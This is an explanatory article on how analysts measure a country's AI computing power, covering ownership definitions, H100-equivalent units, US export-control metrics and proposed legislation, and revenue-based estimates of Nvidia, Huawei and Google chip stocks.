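# Measuring how much AI computing power a country has

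## What a country's AI compute is and who wants it measured

A country's AI compute is its hardware capacity for training and running AI models. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built or mainly sold for this work in data centres, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Few companies or governments publish how much they have, so analysts estimate the amount from chip sellers' accounts, factory output, smuggling cases, rental deals and the electricity that data centres use. Their totals for the same country often disagree, partly because they count different things as AI compute.

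### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is of little use alone. Its maker packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. A server manufacturer then mounts several chips, often eight, in one chassis with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. Technicians slide the servers into a rack, a tall cabinet with shared power and cabling. Some newer designs are sold as whole racks, including one from Nvidia in which 72 chips work together almost as a single machine. A cluster is a group of racks connected by a fast network so that thousands of chips can share one job. A data centre is the building that houses this equipment, along with its power supply and cooling, and it may hold several clusters.

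Analysts can count at any point along this chain, but their counts are unlikely to match. Chips can sit unused until servers, buildings and grid connections are ready, so a tally of chips sold will exceed a tally of chips at work. Counting buildings causes a different error, because a data centre may do little AI work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, raised this problem in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). It cited a Google study that put machine learning at under 15% of the company's energy use in 2019–21. That share has surely risen since, but it is still hard to tell AI hardware from the rest.

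Computing capacity is a speed, measured in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers at its peak. Analysts often express a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's and adding the results. Training a model takes a total number of operations, and the total that a group of chips can complete is their combined peak speed multiplied by the time they run and the fraction of peak speed they reach. For example, ten thousand H100s have a peak of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of peak they would complete roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Half as many chips would take 180 days to complete the same number.

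Even careful people confuse a total amount of computation with a rate, partly because the abbreviations look alike. FLOP means a floating-point operation, while FLOPS means floating-point operations per second. The OECD, for example, described the growth of training compute, which is a total, in FLOPS, which is a rate. When a national figure lacks "per second", or a figure for a training run includes it, the writer may have meant the other quantity.

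Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but developers train a model a few times and users query it constantly, so inference usually takes more over the model's life, as the OECD pointed out. Most AI chips can do both, so a country's total compute does not indicate how much is used to make new models.

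A total also needs a date. The stock is the capacity that exists on a given day, and the flow is what a country adds over a period, such as a year's chip production. When hardware is growing fast, the two can be close in size and easy to confuse.

### Whose compute it is

Suppose an American company keeps 10,000 H100s in a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of them to a Chinese firm. The chips count as American if we measure owned compute, which is the capacity that belongs to a country's firms. They count as Malaysian if we measure located compute, the capacity on a country's soil. They count as Chinese if we measure accessible compute, the capacity that a country's users can reach, including by renting abroad. Small changes in the deal can change which country the chips count towards.

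| Arrangement for the same 10,000 chips | Owned | Located | Accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia rents them to a Chinese firm | United States | Malaysia | China |
| Chinese firm buys them and runs them in Malaysia for itself | China | Malaysia | China |
| American company in Malaysia rents them to Malaysian customers | United States | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Chinese firm keeps them in China and rents them to a Malaysian customer | China | China | Malaysia |

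Which of the three definitions is right depends on the question. Accessible compute is the one to use when asking which models Chinese laboratories could train this year, but the compute on Chinese soil matters much more when asking what China would keep if foreign suppliers cut it off. In 2023 the OECD told policymakers that they would have to decide for themselves whether compute is "domestic" when a foreign company owns it or when it sits in another country.

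Accessible compute can mean the capacity a country's users are renting now or the capacity they could rent. The sum below works only for current rentals, because each chip then has one user at a time and the national totals add up to the world total. Under the broader definition, an idle chip in a public cloud would count toward nearly every country's total.

### The sum behind the estimates

One accounting identity organises almost all work on the subject:

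**accessible compute = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad − retired chips − capacity rented out to foreigners**

Every term has to be in the same unit and refer to the same date. The analyst adds up imports, production, smuggling and retirements over the years to that date, but counts the two rental terms as they stand on it. Suppose a country has legally imported 1,000,000 H100e, made 400,000, smuggled in 300,000 and retired 150,000, which leaves 1,550,000 on its soil. Its firms rent 250,000 abroad, and foreigners rent 50,000 of the chips on its soil. Its accessible compute is then 1,550,000 + 250,000 − 50,000 = 1,750,000 H100e.

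The arithmetic is simple, but estimates go wrong when analysts decide which chips belong in each term. Domestic production has to exclude chips that the country exports. Chips that its firms own and run abroad have no separate term, so the analyst must count them with rented capacity or leave them out. The same chip can also belong to different terms at different times. A Malaysian company might buy a chip legally, rent it to a Chinese customer in the spring and sell it to a smuggler in the autumn. An analyst who adds a rental estimate from May to a smuggling estimate from December will then count that chip twice. An analyst who leaves out retirements is assuming that every chip ever delivered still runs.

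Because most of the terms are uncertain, careful estimators give each one a range and combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each term from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval, which the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Suppose the 90% intervals are 900 to 1,100 for legally imported chips and 100 to 500 for smuggled ones. Adding the low ends and the high ends gives 1,000 to 1,600. If the errors are bell-shaped and independent, the simulation gives a narrower interval, about 1,080 to 1,520, because both terms are seldom extreme in the same direction at once. Errors with a common cause undo that narrowing. The interval also depends on the estimator's judgement about each range, and it does not account for any channel that nobody thought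 to include.

### Who asks for the number

Economic planners took an early interest in measuring AI compute. The OECD wanted to help governments work out how much AI compute their country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. It worried that countries were writing national AI strategies without knowing whether they had the machines to carry them out, and that gaps would widen between rich and poor countries and between companies and universities. It concluded that no country had "sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for," its own capacity. In one place, the summary on the OECD website omits the word "sufficient", which makes the claim stronger.

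National AI compute was hard to measure because a handful of hardware and cloud companies dominate the market and treat figures on their customers as commercial secrets, and many users don't track their own compute. Of the 118 people who completed the OECD survey, who were chosen for knowing something about AI compute, 27% reported measuring their capacity and 31% reported that they did not. The survey predates most of the current building boom. China's government does publish official totals for national computing power, but it uses its own definitions.

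Washington's interest in measuring China's AI compute comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and officials cannot judge whether the restrictions work without some idea of how much compute China has despite them. James Moylan, who represents Guam, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) on 21 November 2025 with one Democratic and one Republican colleague. According to its opening section, controls should adapt to China's progress and to new methods of evasion, so Congress must know the current and projected state of Chinese AI. The advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill for the same reason in *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025).

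Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner followed in August 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act*, as part of a package that Husted promised would "strengthen our understanding of China's action", in words that the news agency IANS (2026) reported. Under the House text the Secretary of Commerce would write the report; under the Senate text the Secretaries of Commerce and State would do it together. Either way the first report would be due 180 days after enactment, with further ones each year for three years. On hardware, officials would have to cover:

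- China's aggregate AI computing capacity, with the number and types of chips and server systems at the five most capable entities and their combined computing power;
- the countries and companies that supplied this capacity;
- the locations of data centres for advanced AI, with their energy and computing capacity;
- how far Chinese entities use compute remotely, through cloud services, data centres abroad or evasion of US controls;
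- the quantities and routes of US-controlled chips diverted to mainland China, the capacity they provide and their share of the Chinese total;
- the number of AI chips that Chinese designers produced in the past year, and a projection for the next.

This is close to the accounting identity, but it leaves out retired chips and Chinese capacity that foreigners rent. The provision on diverted chips is the most demanding, because stating a share of the total requires estimating the total. The provision on remote use is the loosest, because officials need only assess "the degree" of it and could comply without giving a number. That is a weakness, since rented chips already matter to regulators. Congress has a separate bill on them, the Remote Access Security Act, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, as *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even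 with chip controls* (2026) mentions.

The House sponsors' text refers to the five most capable "entities in China", and the senators' text to the five most capable "PRC entities". A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore seems to fall outside the first phrase but might fall inside the second. Neither text defines "entity", and both place the breakdown under capacity "in" the country, so it is unclear whether officials should count the chips that these firms own elsewhere.

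Enacting the legislation would not guarantee a public total either. Both texts call for an unclassified report with an optional classified annex, but the unclassified part must cover only last year's chip production, projected production with the factories responsible, and the spread of Chinese AI technology abroad. Officials could put figures for the stock, diverted chips and rented capacity in the annex. The senators' text also makes the required public figures subject to the protection of intelligence sources.

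Neither bill has made much progress. The House bill went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *China AI Power Report Act (H.R.6275)* lists it as pending. In June 2026 Moylan also submitted the same reporting requirement as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Senate version, S. 5382, is with the Committee on Foreign Relations, according to *S. 5382 (119th)* by the bill tracker PolicySoup. AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* lists no action since the bill was introduced on 7 August.

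Other requests from Congress focus more on AI models than on computing hardware. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) describes a draft spending bill that would have the State Department compare Chinese and American AI systems. Congress had already given the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million to evaluate Chinese models and estimate how far they trail American ones.

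The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, or SCALE Act, a discussion draft by U.S. Representative John Moolenaar dated 14 April 2026, proposes a more ambitious hardware count. It covers several "countries of concern", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Each quarter, officials would separately estimate the AI hardware installed in those countries, the hardware that their entities own or control elsewhere, and the hardware that others own abroad but that is "legally available" to them through remote access. They would then express the total as a percentage of the hardware in the United States. This method is much better than the one in the China AI Power Report Act because it makes clear how to treat a chip in Malaysia, whoever owns it.

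This measure has flaws too. "Legally available" is a broad definition of access. Taken literally, it includes cloud capacity that no Chinese firm has rented, although the Secretary of Commerce would have some discretion over which remote use counts. The percentage also compares compute that Chinese firms can access with compute located in the United States, since the American figure includes only hardware "physically present in and intended for use within the United States". That figure would exclude chips that American companies run in Malaysia for their own purposes.

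These details matter because the SCALE Act would base export decisions on the estimate. By default, officials would deny any export licence that pushed the adversaries' combined hardware above 5% of the American amount. Suppose the United States had 20 million H100e at home, so the limit was 1 million. Suppose also that analysts estimated the adversaries' total at 900,000, with a 90% interval of 650,000 to 1.3 million. Officials using the central estimate could approve more exports, even though there would be a real chance that the adversaries had already passed the limit.

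## Putting different chips and server systems on one scale

Chips differ so much that a count of units means little. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, can do about fifteen times as many operations per second as the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to fit under American export limits and sold to China. H100-equivalents allow for such differences, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates them with this formula:

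**H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)**

The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, can perform 624 trillion, so it counts as 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.32 H100-equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUv7 can perform 4,614 trillion, or 2.3 H100e, so a million of them would count as 2.3 million H100e.

Speeds in the table below are in trillions of dense operations per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory, and rated power is roughly the most it draws continuously.

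| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rated power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 0.32 | 40 or 80 | 1.5–2.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 192 | 7.4 | not published |
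| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | about 670 | 0.34 | 32 or 64 | 1.6 | 400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | about 1,520 | 0.77 | 128 | 3.2 | 700 |

Many of these figures come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and most of the rest come from manufacturers' specifications. We back-calculated the 8-bit speeds for Huawei's chips from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It converts 600,000 910Bs to 201,798 H100e and 650,000 910Cs to 498,971 H100e, or 0.34 and 0.77 H100e per chip. Using 16-bit speeds instead barely changes the figure for the 910C but raises the 910B's to 0.38, which adds about 26,000 H100e to the total for the same 600,000 chips.

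Even the B200 has two plausible H100e values, because Nvidia rates it at 4,500 trillion operations per second in an ordinary server and 5,000 trillion in a 72-chip rack. ChinaTalk counts it as about 2.5 H100e, probably because it uses the higher rating.

### Shorter numbers and skipped zeros

Halving the length of the numbers a chip works on usually lets it do about twice as many operations per second and halves the data it has to move. It also reduces accuracy, because a 16-bit format can represent 65,536 different values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format only 16. The shortest format the H100 and the Ascend 910C support is 8 bits. The B200 also supports 4 bits, where its peak is 9,000 trillion operations per second. One B200 is equivalent to about three 910Cs when both work at 8 or 16 bits, and to about six when the B200 can use 4 bits and the 910C uses 8.

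Using 8 bits as the standard lowers the rating of chips that run no faster at 8 bits than at 16. AMD's MI250X peaks at 383 trillion operations per second at both, so the roughly 3,000 that ChinaTalk thinks China bought count as only 582 H100e. Comparing the MI250X with the H100 at 16 bits instead would raise the count to about 1,160.

"8-bit" also covers both integers and floating-point numbers, and Epoch AI accepts either. The 910C's 8-bit mode handles only integers. That is good enough for running many finished models, but developers who train in 8 bits use floating point, so a 910C has to train at 16 bits. Its speed is then 752 ÷ 1,979 = 0.38 times that of an H100 training in 8 bits, half its H100e value.

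These choices can greatly change a comparison between countries. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 if China received no American chips, legally or otherwise. The range comes from how the forecast counts Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and the newer B300, not from uncertainty about factory output. The lower figure uses their 8-bit speed, and the higher one uses their 4-bit speed.

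A B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the Chinese chips in the forecast have no 4-bit mode and keep the same value. The ratio rises by a factor of only 2.3, presumably because some of the American total consists of chips such as Google's TPUs, which can't train in 4 bits either. IFP also worked out what would happen if the United States allowed unlimited sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The advantage would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.0 times, apparently at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times at 4 bits. (The report's summary has 1.2 as the lowest value.)

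The 8-bit figure better describes how developers used their chips in late 2025. IFP found no evidence that any leading company was using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train large models. Some companies stored finished models in 4 bits, but an H100 can do that too, by reading the 4-bit numbers from memory and calculating with them in 8 bits. Developers were already experimenting with 4-bit arithmetic, though, so a ratio for a later year should be higher in the range.

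Sparsity causes simpler errors. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four numbers in a block are zero, and Nvidia's data sheets often print the doubled speed, which is 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 8 bits. Few models have zeros in the right places, so analysts prefer the dense figure, which assumes that the chip performs every multiplication. The chip designer Qualcomm (2025) also treats the dense figure as the hardware's true performance.

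Sparse and dense figures are easy to mix up. IFP lists a server with eight A100s at 5,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but eight times the A100's dense figure of 312 trillion is only about 2,500 trillion. The listed value looks like Nvidia's sparse figure, while the values for newer servers are dense. Using a sparse figure for the H100 in the H100e formula, and dense figures for the other chips, would halve the value of every other chip.

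### What the H20 is worth

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Measured by operations per second, these chips equal 1,495,352 × 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 224,000 H100e. Nvidia designed the H20 to do fewer operations per second than the H100 but gave it faster memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips equal 1,495,352 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35, or about 1.8 million H100s. That is nearly four times ChinaTalk's figure for all the AI chips China has legally imported, which is about 460,000 H100e measured by operations.

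The more accurate figure depends on how many times the chip uses each number it reads from memory. In training, the chip processes thousands of words together, so it uses each parameter it reads in thousands of multiplications. Memory easily supplies data fast enough, so arithmetic speed is the limit. For training, an H20 therefore counts as about 0.15 of an H100.

A trained model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and with a single user, it is used in only two operations each time it is read, a multiplication and an addition. The H100 could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read that byte, so almost all of its arithmetic capacity is idle. The H20 could do only 74, but that is still far more than the two needed, and it reads memory 19%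 faster than the H100.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. We can estimate when the H100 becomes faster by considering only the parameters. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 74 ÷ 2 = 37 simultaneous users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44, and at about 295 users it is 6.7 times as fast. The H20 compares better in real workloads, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's conversation, which users can't share. With long conversations, memory speed can remain the limit even when a chip serves many users.

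Before a model can answer, it has to read the user's prompt. This stage of inference behaves more like training because the model can process many of the prompt's tokens together. ChinaTalk's remark that the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models is therefore too broad. It holds when the model is writing answers for small groups of users or in long conversations, but not when it is reading long prompts.

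The choice of measure also affects how Chinese chips compare. A 910C has 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth but only 77% of its 8-bit speed, so counting operations understates its usefulness for some inference, though much less than it does for the H20. ChinaTalk acknowledges that memory and software matter but uses operations because it lacks a better unit. Reporting separate totals for operations and memory bandwidth would be more informative than reporting only one.

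### The unit in American export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, uses its own unit, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If a chip supports several lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting products. For an H100 at 8 bits, the product is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the 16-bit speed gives the same result. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added TPP to BIS's rules. An exporter had complained that the previous measure relied on the word "operations", which the industry did not use consistently.

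*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists the main limits as a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 combined with a "performance density" of 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just over the higher limit. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, well under that limit, and its large area keeps its performance density low.

BIS used the same unit for whole countries in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. Most countries outside a group of close allies, other than those such as China that already faced a near-ban, could have licensed imports with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. BIS did not express this as a number of chips, but the conversion is simple:

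**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s**

*Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes the cap as roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could have doubled it by giving the US government security assurances, and chips that failed or left the country would no longer have counted toward the cap.

The cap was a poor measure of how much compute a country could have had. It excluded chips below the export-control limits, so a country could have imported 100,000 H20s, with more memory bandwidth than 100,000 H100s, without using any of its allowance. Approved data-centre companies had allowances that did not count towards the country's. For a company based outside the allied group, the allowance started at 633 million TPP per country, or 40,000 H100s, and rose to 5,064 million, or 320,000 H100s, in 2027.

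The cap would also have allowed less computing power with some chips than with others. A B300 in an eight-chip server has a TPP of 54,000, because the 4-bit speed gives the highest product. A country could have imported about 14,600 of them, equivalent to only 33,000 H100e. IFP criticises TPP because it adds 4-bit and 8-bit performance together as if they were interchangeable. IFP's earlier forecast, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), used TPP and put the American advantage in 2026 production at 31 times, between the later figures of 21 and 49.

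On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Regulators still use TPP but have since paired it with memory bandwidth. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, but the B200 meets neither.

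### From chips to servers and racks

For a server or a rack, exporters simply add up the TPP of the chips inside, according to the August 2026 copy of the regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile. Analysts do the same with H100e. The results for some common systems are as follows:

| System | AI chips | H100e | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with H200s | 8 | 8 | 38 |
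| Server with B200s | 8 | 18 | 64 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 182 | 576 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 295 | 1,229 |

Huawei's system beats Nvidia's rack by about 60% on operations and by more than double on memory bandwidth. But it needs over five times as many chips, and by IFP's figures its performance per watt is 2.5 times lower than that of the best Blackwell servers. IFP considers the comparison misleading because customers can join either company's systems into larger clusters. The size of the largest system on sale is also a poor measure of a country's compute if its factories can make only a few of them.

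The sums don't include the speed of the links between chips. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange intermediate results, and they sit idle while they wait. Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 GB/s for each H100 and 1,800 GB/s for each B200, while PCIe 4.0, a common standard for connecting computer parts, carries 64 GB/s. Blablová and Rahman put the bandwidth of Huawei's equivalent, the Unified Bus, at less than half that of NVLink.

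H100e doesn't account for any of this. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links, because export rules at the time limited link speed. ChinaTalk counts 116,423 H800s as 116,423 H100e.

Links between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few for each token. When the experts sit on different chips, each token has to travel to the right experts and the results have to come back, many times over. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that many operators keep this traffic inside one server because the network between servers is too slow. Huawei designed CloudMatrix so that all 384 chips can exchange data directly. Each chip has two processor dies, and in one arrangement 320 dies hold one expert each. Even so, moving tokens to and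 from the experts took about 36% of the response time in a later Huawei test, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

Nvidia's advertising shows roughly how much fast links between chips can add to performance. The company has claimed that a chip in its 72-chip rack delivers 30 times the inference performance of an H200, although the H100e ratio is only 2.5. IFP attributed a factor of 2 to running the new chip at 4 bits and the old one at 8. It attributed a factor of 3.5 to the links, because Nvidia tested a large mixture-of-experts model that had to respond quickly, and the H200s had fast links only within groups of eight. Dividing 30 by both factors leaves 4.3, the same ratio Nvidia found when it tested a B200 against an H200 at 8 bits without the large rack.

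The remaining factor of 4.3 is still higher than the B200's advantage in 8-bit operations (2.3 times) or memory bandwidth (1.7 times), so neither ratio would have predicted the result. An analyst also couldn't add a constant bonus for links to the formula, because the advantage fell from 30 times to 5 when the model needed to produce only four tokens per second for each user. Industry experts told IFP that small models lose little or nothing without large racks, and most training doesn't need them either.

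### Advertised and delivered speed

Chips run below their advertised peak in practice. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured H100s at 700 to 750 trillion operations per second on dense 16-bit matrix multiplication, against a peak of 989 trillion. Blablová and Rahman cite this result and tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They infer that the 910C achieved about 593 trillion operations per second, or roughly 80% of its peak, which would be a larger share than the H100 achieved.

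That inference looks wrong. The 593 trillion is 60% of the H100's advertised speed, but DeepSeek presumably compared two chips that it had run. Taking 60% of the H100's measured speed gives 420 to 450 trillion, or 56% to 60% of the 910C's peak. Blablová and Rahman don't say what workload DeepSeek used, so this estimate is rough. If 0.60 is the right ratio, ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs equal 390,000 H100e, not 499,000.

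Huawei's own tests look better. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, ran the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384. Each chip read prompts at 6,688 tokens per second and wrote answers at 1,943, with an average of less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. For each trillion operations per second of peak speed, this was 4.45 tokens per second for reading and 1.29 for writing, both higher than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

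Dividing by peak operations makes the 910C look better at generating text, because memory bandwidth usually limits that task and the 910C has about a quarter more bandwidth per operation than the H100. This doesn't explain its lead in reading prompts, where arithmetic is the limit. Huawei's engineers had tuned the software closely to the hardware and evidently got high performance from it, but an ordinary customer might get less. The result also depends on how fast the answers have to arrive. When the engineers cut the time limit from 50 milliseconds to 15, each chip's output fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538.

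In the other Huawei test, in August 2025, 144 chips reportedly produced about 345,000 tokens per second, or 2,400 per chip, at an average of 50 milliseconds. That is 24% more per chip than in June. Better software may not account for all of the gain, because the set-ups differed, but the chips had the same H100e value in both tests.

These system tests cover only inference. Developers complain that CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, is unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand chips. According to IFP, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the Chinese government made it work with Huawei. ChinaTalk considers the real performance of Huawei's hardware an open question until the hardware appears in ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of AI cloud services. For training, 0.77 H100e per 910C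 is probably best treated as an upper limit.

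## Counting chips from sellers' accounts

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many AI chips it sells, but as a listed company it has to publish its revenue. Dividing the revenue from AI chips by their average price gives an estimate of the number sold. Epoch AI has done this in detail for Nvidia, whose chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and has adapted the method to other sellers.

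### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The calculation starts with the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division, which Nvidia splits each quarter into Compute and Networking. Epoch AI leaves out Networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute has been 80–85% of the division's revenue in recent years. It includes a little software and rented computing, which brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024, and Epoch assumes that 95–99% of Compute revenue comes from hardware.

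Dividing this revenue among chip models is harder. Nvidia publishes no consistent breakdown, so the analysts piece one together from what its executives tell investors. For the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, Nvidia said Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of compute revenue and H20 sales were $4.6 billion. The analysts group similar chips, such as the H100 and H200 (together called Hopper below). They ignore minor chips such as the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, so its revenue ends up in the Hopper total.

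Prices come from press reports, analysts' estimates and a few remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang:

| Chip | Period | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H800 | 2022–23 | $25,000–35,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
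| B200 | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Nvidia sells some chips already mounted in complete servers, and its compute revenue then includes the chassis and other parts. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight chips alone. If Nvidia sold every chip this way and booked the whole price as compute revenue, dividing by the price of a bare chip would give a count 38% too high. The real error is probably much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers. According to a 2023 article, complete servers made up about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so parts other than AI chips would account for less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI uses wider and somewhat higher price ranges instead of modelling this separately.

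As an example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in its fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud services leaves $99.2 billion. About $11 billion of that came from Blackwell, nearly all in the last quarter, and about 13%, or $12.9 billion, came from the H20. The remaining $75.3 billion came almost entirely from Hopper. Each price below is the geometric mean of its range, which is the square root of the product of the low and high prices.

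| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| All | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million | | 3.58 million |

The estimate depends most on the price of Hopper chips. The same revenue would mean 3.0 million chips at $25,000 each, but only 2.4 million at $32,000. The split between models also matters, because a million dollars bought about 35 H100e as Hopper chips, 68 as B200s and 12 as H20s. Attributing $5 billion of revenue to Blackwell instead of Hopper would therefore raise the total by about 160,000 H100e, even though the number of chips would fall.

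Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. For a given chip and quarter, the 90% interval usually runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Epoch AI also spreads the results over calendar quarters, because Nvidia's financial year ends in January.

### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method by disclosing that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model estimated about 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s).

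The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips (6.84 million in the model against Huang's 7 million), but not in computing power, because a Blackwell chip in a large rack counts as about 2.5 H100e. On that basis the model's total is roughly 10.7 million H100e and Huang's is 11.5 million, so the model is about 7% too low.

Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million chips would contain only about 5 million pieces of silicon. Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. It priced every Blackwell chip as part of a rack system, but standalone B200s and B300s are cheaper, and the less powerful B100 is cheaper still. Its central prices imply Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion. If that revenue came from 3 million chips, the average price would be $33,000, at the very bottom of Epoch AI's range for the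 B200.

The figures for Hopper revenue also disagree. Huang said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. A price near $30,000 brings the count close to Huang's, but then his revenue figure looks too low. He may have rounded it heavily.

The agreement on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. The corrected model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so the analysts raised their price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. Because they used Huang's figure to set the price, that figure can't fully confirm the count. The Blackwell comparison looks like a better test, and the model's estimate was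 off by 15% in that case.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google has historically kept its TPUs and rented out their use, so there are no sales to outside customers to count. But it buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and has TSMC manufacture them. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips and networking as a single figure, which was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Its executives said custom processors made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of this to Google, or roughly $12 billion.

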